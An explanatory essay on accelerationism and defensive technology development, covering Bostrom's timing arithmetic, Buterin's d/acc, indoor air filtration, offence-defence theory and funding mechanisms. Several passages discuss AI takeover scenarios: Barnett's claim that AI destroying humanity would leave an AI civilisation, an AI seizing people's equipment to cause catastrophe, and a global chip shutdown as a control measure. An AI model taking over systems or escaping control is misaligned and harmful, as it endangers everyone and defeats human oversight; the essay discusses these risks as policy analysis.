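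Both judgments make sense if only present people count. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points would save an expected 800 million of the eight billion people now alive, far more than die in a year. Cutting it by one point would save an expected 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million or so who would die in a decade. (Barnett says nearly a billion, which looks too high even if AI could prevent every death.) But if future generations together count for ten times as much as everyone now alive, even the decade's delay becomes worthwhile.

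Charlie Guthmann, replying to the post, objected that someone who claims not to know the harms can't then assume the benefits. Guthmann estimated that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval, so even very capable AI in 2030 might not change many prescriptions until the 2040s. The objection is fair, although a benefit twenty years away is still much easier to predict than the state of the galaxy. Extinction is also an unusual case, because we can know that there will be no people in a million years if everyone dies this century, without knowing what people would otherwise be doing then.

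Barnett's answer to that applies only to AI. If AI systems destroyed humanity, he argues, they would probably build their own civilisation, so the loss would be terrible for people now alive but would not leave the universe empty. He adds that preventing a takeover may only postpone humans' loss of control. David Denkenberger replied that even if humans have a 99% chance of eventually losing control, the remaining 1% is still an astronomical stake, provided that a future under human control would be much better. Toby Tremlett raised the case closest to Clancy's, that a bioweapon might kill everyone before AI can look after itself. Once the power stations failed, there would be no AI civilisation either.

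Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

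(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

At that limit, people would be accepting a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of a very long life, and most would surely refuse. The limit also depends on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

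The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom was more guarded in the online discussion of the paper, saying that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. His calculation therefore shows what follows from giving future generations no weight, but most people's ethics gives them at least some.

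### Who holds power afterwards

Clancy's model gives everyone alive at a given time the same income. It includes terrorists only as a yearly death rate and has no governments, so nobody in it can seize or lose power. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a safe and prosperous dictatorship would qualify as a success, so we can't use it to test step (b), that good actors will hold the advantage.

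Power can affect more than how people share the gains, which makes this more important. Clancy also reduces everything after the world is transformed to a single number, and assumes that faster science can change humanity's chance of getting there but not how good life is afterwards. The model would therefore leave out the loss if an extra year of science helped a tyrant take power permanently.

Even a tiny effect of this kind could decide the answer. Suppose a decent future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare and a future under a lasting tyranny is worth 500. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days. If it also raised the chance of tyranny by 1 in 16,500, the expected loss would cancel that gain. Lowering the chance by the same amount would double the gain. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the model's conclusion holds only for someone who already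 believes that faster science does not change the balance of power.

The LEAP panel did consider political power, but only in connection with AI. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's measure, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance of at least two of the other eight joining them if AI progress is rapid. Experts who gave higher probabilities argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. These forecasters have often been wrong about AI, but so far they have mostly underestimated it.

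## Proposals to develop defensive technology first

Clancy treats science as a single thing that goes faster or slower, but funders choose among projects. A government that can't tell whether faster science is safe overall may still know that it wants a vaccine before anyone can make the virus. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its supporters think a good equilibrium is possible but that people have to build it, so they accept step (b) of the accelerationist argument, that good actors will hold the advantage, only if people do so. They replace step (d), that going faster helps, with the claim that speeding up the right things helps.

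In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed developing defensive technologies before dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology that was feasible and profitable, but thought people might change the order in which technologies arrived. One of his main examples was molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. He wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many countries or groups could make such weapons. In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

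Suppose that, at the present pace, a new weapon is 14 years away and the defence against it is 19 years away, leaving people exposed for five years. Doubling the pace of all research would cut the exposure to two and a half years. Making only the defensive research 36% faster would eliminate it, because the defence would also be ready in 14 years. This targeted speed-up would work only if funders could tell which research is defensive.

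In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for funders and regulators. They describe three ways one technology can reduce the danger from another. In a virus laboratory, for example, better seals make the work safer, a vaccine protects people if the virus escapes, and a harmless stand-in virus may let researchers avoid the dangerous one, just as solar power replaces coal. Sandbrink and colleagues think such efforts can be worthwhile even after a harmful technology has spread, but funders have to foresee the harm and be able to influence the timing.

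### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

The best-known version is now d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of the e/acc outlook, and thinks that regulators delay medicines for too long and that even a decade's delay to technology in general would be extremely harmful. But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead to the safest technologies. He points out that air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because people set out to fix them.

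Buterin sorts defences into four kinds. Large-scale physical defence includes ordinary infrastructure as well as armies, and his example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded. Biological defence includes far-ultraviolet lamps, which are meant to kill airborne viruses in occupied rooms. The other two kinds concern information, and he separates them by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with clear attacks such as breaking into a phone, so it includes GrapheneOS, a hardened operating system for phones. Info defence deals with things like misleading posts, where people often disagree about who is at fault. It includes Community Notes, the system on Twitter, now X, that displays a correction when people from across the political spectrum rate it as helpful.

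The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because Buterin wants defences that don't rely on a powerful authority. He thinks Switzerland can leave so much to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects that places where attack is easy will go through a period of war and then reach "an equilibrium of rule by the strongest". *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

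Under d/acc, nobody has to decide who the good actors are. Buterin wants technology that protects people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A door lock, for example, protects anyone inside, even a gangster, from anyone trying to break in. Better defence therefore favours good actors only if bad actors do most of the attacking. This condition holds for burglary, but less so for dictatorship, where the dictator's victims already live under his control.

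### Cleaner indoor air

Buterin's biodefence fund, Balvi, takes its inspiration from the engineers who defeated cholera in the nineteenth century by cleaning the water. It wants to do the same for air. People with an airborne disease breathe out tiny particles that can hang in a room for a long time. If the air is well mixed, the concentration of virus settles at

C = E / (λV),

where E is the rate at which sick people breathe out virus, V is the volume of the room and λ is the number of times an hour that clean air replaces the old. A classroom with two air changes an hour would have a third as much virus in the air if filters added the equivalent of four more. A filter doesn't have to recognise a virus to remove it, so it also works against one that nobody has seen before, including one that somebody has designed to evade vaccines.

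Small reductions in transmission compound over an outbreak. If each infected person infected three others, one case would lead to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halved transmission, there would be about 58. If masks and staying at home then prevented another 40% of infections, each case would cause an average of 0.9 more and the outbreak would die out. Buterin imagines people defeating a pandemic in 2042 in much this way. In his scenario, the air in most buildings is already filtered, pocket testers detect the new virus, and about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected.

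Air filters protect people much less when someone coughs from half a metre away, and they do nothing to stop diseases that spread through water or insects. There is also little evidence on how many infections they prevent. In the Italian region of Marche, pupils in classrooms with mechanical ventilation caught Covid much less often than other pupils, but only about 3% of classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. In an Australian trial, care-home residents had fewer infections when their bedrooms had filters, but the difference could have been due to chance.

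Air filters are of little use to an attacker, while research on dangerous viruses can help attackers as much as defenders. However, fear of infecting its own people might stop a government from releasing a virus, and clean air at home would reduce that fear. The danger is smaller if the intended victims also have clean air, which is a good reason for Balvi's rule that the projects it funds must be open source.

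Filters are fairly cheap. Suppose a classroom needs two units that cost $250 each and last five years, plus $200 a year for replacement filters and $25 for electricity. That comes to $325 a year, or $13 for each of 25 pupils. Covering the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools would cost about $650 million a year. Rebuilding the ventilation in old schools would cost far more.

Finding someone to pay is harder, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. If a filter costs an employer $300 a year, saves it $200 in sick leave, and saves $500 for the people its staff would have infected, society gains $400 but the employer loses $100. Cities solved this problem for water by charging all residents for the pipes, and building codes could do something similar for air. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne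 infection, but building owners can ignore it unless a government makes it compulsory. American schools could spend part of about $190 billion in federal pandemic aid on ventilation, but had to commit the last of it by September 2024.

### Whether defence can be separated from attack

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to be separated. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, and he thought they could succeed for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. He saw no general cure, and recommended patience, flexibility and good judgement from day to day.

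The objection that defensive technology can also be used to attack holds for general knowledge. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and an AI model that can repair software can usually attack it. The objection applies less clearly to finished products. An air filter, for example, has no known use in starting an epidemic. Differential development also needs only to delay the attack until the defence is in place. Keeping the attack out of other hands for five years is enough if the defence takes three years to install, but not if it takes ten. The defenders who got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview had less than eight months.

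Scholars of war raise a different objection, that few weapons are inherently defensive. An army can use tanks to invade a neighbour or to recover a lost province. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the offence-defence balance is specific to each pair of states, because it depends on their geography, skills and aims as well as their weapons. Starlink, for example, kept Ukrainian civilians connected, but Ukraine's forces also used it to guide attack drones. It is not decentralised either. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company runs it, refused to extend coverage for a drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea.

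Better defence can reduce the incentive to strike first. Suppose a country has to spend $3 to overcome each dollar its rival spends on defence, but $6 to hold off each dollar its rival spends on attack. It is at a disadvantage either way, but striking first is cheaper than waiting. If fortifications cut the cost of holding off an attack from $6 to $1, waiting becomes cheaper.

Missile defence can encourage a first strike. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 are enough to deter the attack. If one side then builds a shield that can stop 100 missiles, it can strike first and expect to escape retaliation. The shield would do little against a first strike by all 1,000 of its rival's missiles. The rival therefore has reason to build more missiles or to fire sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union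 limited such shields by treaty in 1972 for roughly this reason. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump announced a much larger shield, the Golden Dome.

Many of these scholars conclude that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention. That seems right for rival states, either of which might attack first. It is much less persuasive when the threat is a terrorist with a virus or a criminal with a stolen password, because the public is always the defender and its air filters don't threaten anyone. The case for d/acc is therefore strongest against criminals, terrorists and natural disease. Between great powers, a new defence may also need a treaty.

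### The time institutions need

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that people who want faster progress confuse building more of what society already understands, such as houses and power lines, with pushing ahead with technologies that could transform society, such as AI and synthetic biology. He would like much more of the first kind of progress. People learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly under stable rules. If technology keeps changing what each stands to gain or lose, they may never learn whom to trust, and the laws and customs that made earlier progress safe may stop working.

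These changes are hard to foresee. Manheim's favourite example is that cars helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from neighbours who would have seen them. A defensive technology could have side effects just as surprising, so his warning applies to d/acc as well as e/acc. He still favours differential progress. He thinks a decision to build AI smarter than people needs broad public consent, but admits he hasn't worked out how to get it.

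Buterin would reply that technology can help institutions too. His examples include pol.is, a program that finds statements on which opposing groups agree, and he also favours prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These tools might help a government decide faster and better, but they don't give it the authority to act, or give a court the years it may need to settle what a new law means.

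### Who gets to choose

Accelerationists object that these proposals give power to whoever decides which technologies are defensive. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a related complaint in an August 2026 manifesto, which Masnick and Beadon quote in *decentralization*. He called the idea that AI is only safe under an extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic". Masnick agreed, but thought Zuckerberg was the last person anyone should trust to distribute that power.

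Buterin also worries about concentrated power. He thinks many plans to save the world give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will behave well. In nine online polls he ran in 2023, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single group monopolise it, though people who answer his polls may not be typical.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticises "plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander had defended. Under plan C, AI companies that care about safety would race to build dangerously powerful AI first, then use their lead to make it safe before their rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is no different from openly wanting one's own country to dominate, because in both cases people accelerate on the grounds that they are the good guys. He quotes an old essay in which Alexander himself called logical argument an "asymmetric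 weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. A lead in AI, like violence, would work equally well for anyone.

Buterin's own proposals carry a similar risk. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he wants wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight AI, models that anyone can download and run. Open models spread power, but attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Decentralisation can therefore undermine the defence that d/acc is also meant to strengthen.

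He would spread the choice of what to fund by a method called quadratic funding. People give money to the projects they like, and a central fund tops up each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under quadratic funding, a project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This favours broad support over wealth, but it doesn't favour defence in particular. Buterin concedes that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. When Twitter influencers collected some of the largest sums in one round, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He has since found that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

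In his newer method, deep funding, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other comparisons. This is a clever way to handle obscure software, but jurors still don't have to consider whether a project could help an attacker.

The accelerationists' objection also applies to leaving things alone, because armies and profitable companies already choose much of what gets developed, and most of them don't ask the public. A government that funds air filters also influences what gets developed, but it takes far less power from others than one that bans a line of research. The objection is therefore much stronger against slowing dangerous technology than against speeding up defences.

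### If the danger arrives first

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that defences might not be ready in time. They might be if powerful AI were fifty years away, but it may be only a few years away, in which case people have to slow the dangerous technology as well as speed up the defences. His earlier examples of smog and acid rain don't help much here, because humanity survived the years of harm they did before anyone fixed them.

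He offers two measures. The milder is legal liability for those who use, supply or develop AI that does serious damage. He would also consider making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their systems. That might work well for a bank, but it would be hard on a hospital that can't afford to replace its old machines.

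If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. Ordinary laptops would be unaffected. The proposal is unusual for someone who dislikes central control, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

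Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, so a pause is useful only if people use it to build defences.

### What defenders had by 2026

Solar power has the best record. Governments subsidised it for decades because they were worried about pollution and the climate, and panel prices fell by about 90% in the ten years after 2009. It is now often the cheapest source of new electricity. But the world's energy-related carbon emissions still reached a record high in 2024, because demand for energy grew and old coal plants kept running. Supporting a safer substitute worked, but not soon enough to prevent a great deal of warming.

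Private donors have supported d/acc on a much smaller scale. Balvi and a sister organisation, CryptoRelief, grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Balvi has funded far-ultraviolet research, open-source vaccines, cheap tests, and air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States. In 2024, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a programme, run by the investor Entrepreneur First, for founders of defensive start-ups. AI companies have also taken up the idea. OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology. Even so, Buterin wrote in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

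Community Notes has spread beyond X, and Meta began testing its own version in 2025. That year, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that a note cuts further reposting of a misleading post by nearly half. But most notes arrive after much of the reposting has already happened, so the total effect is considerably smaller. In software security, defenders have better tools than ever, but open-source maintainers were still falling behind in November 2026.

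Vaccines are the hardest case to judge. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, far faster than for any earlier new disease. Buterin hopes to cut that time to a month, with vaccines that local factories can make and people can give themselves as a nasal spray. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest of the Covid vaccines.
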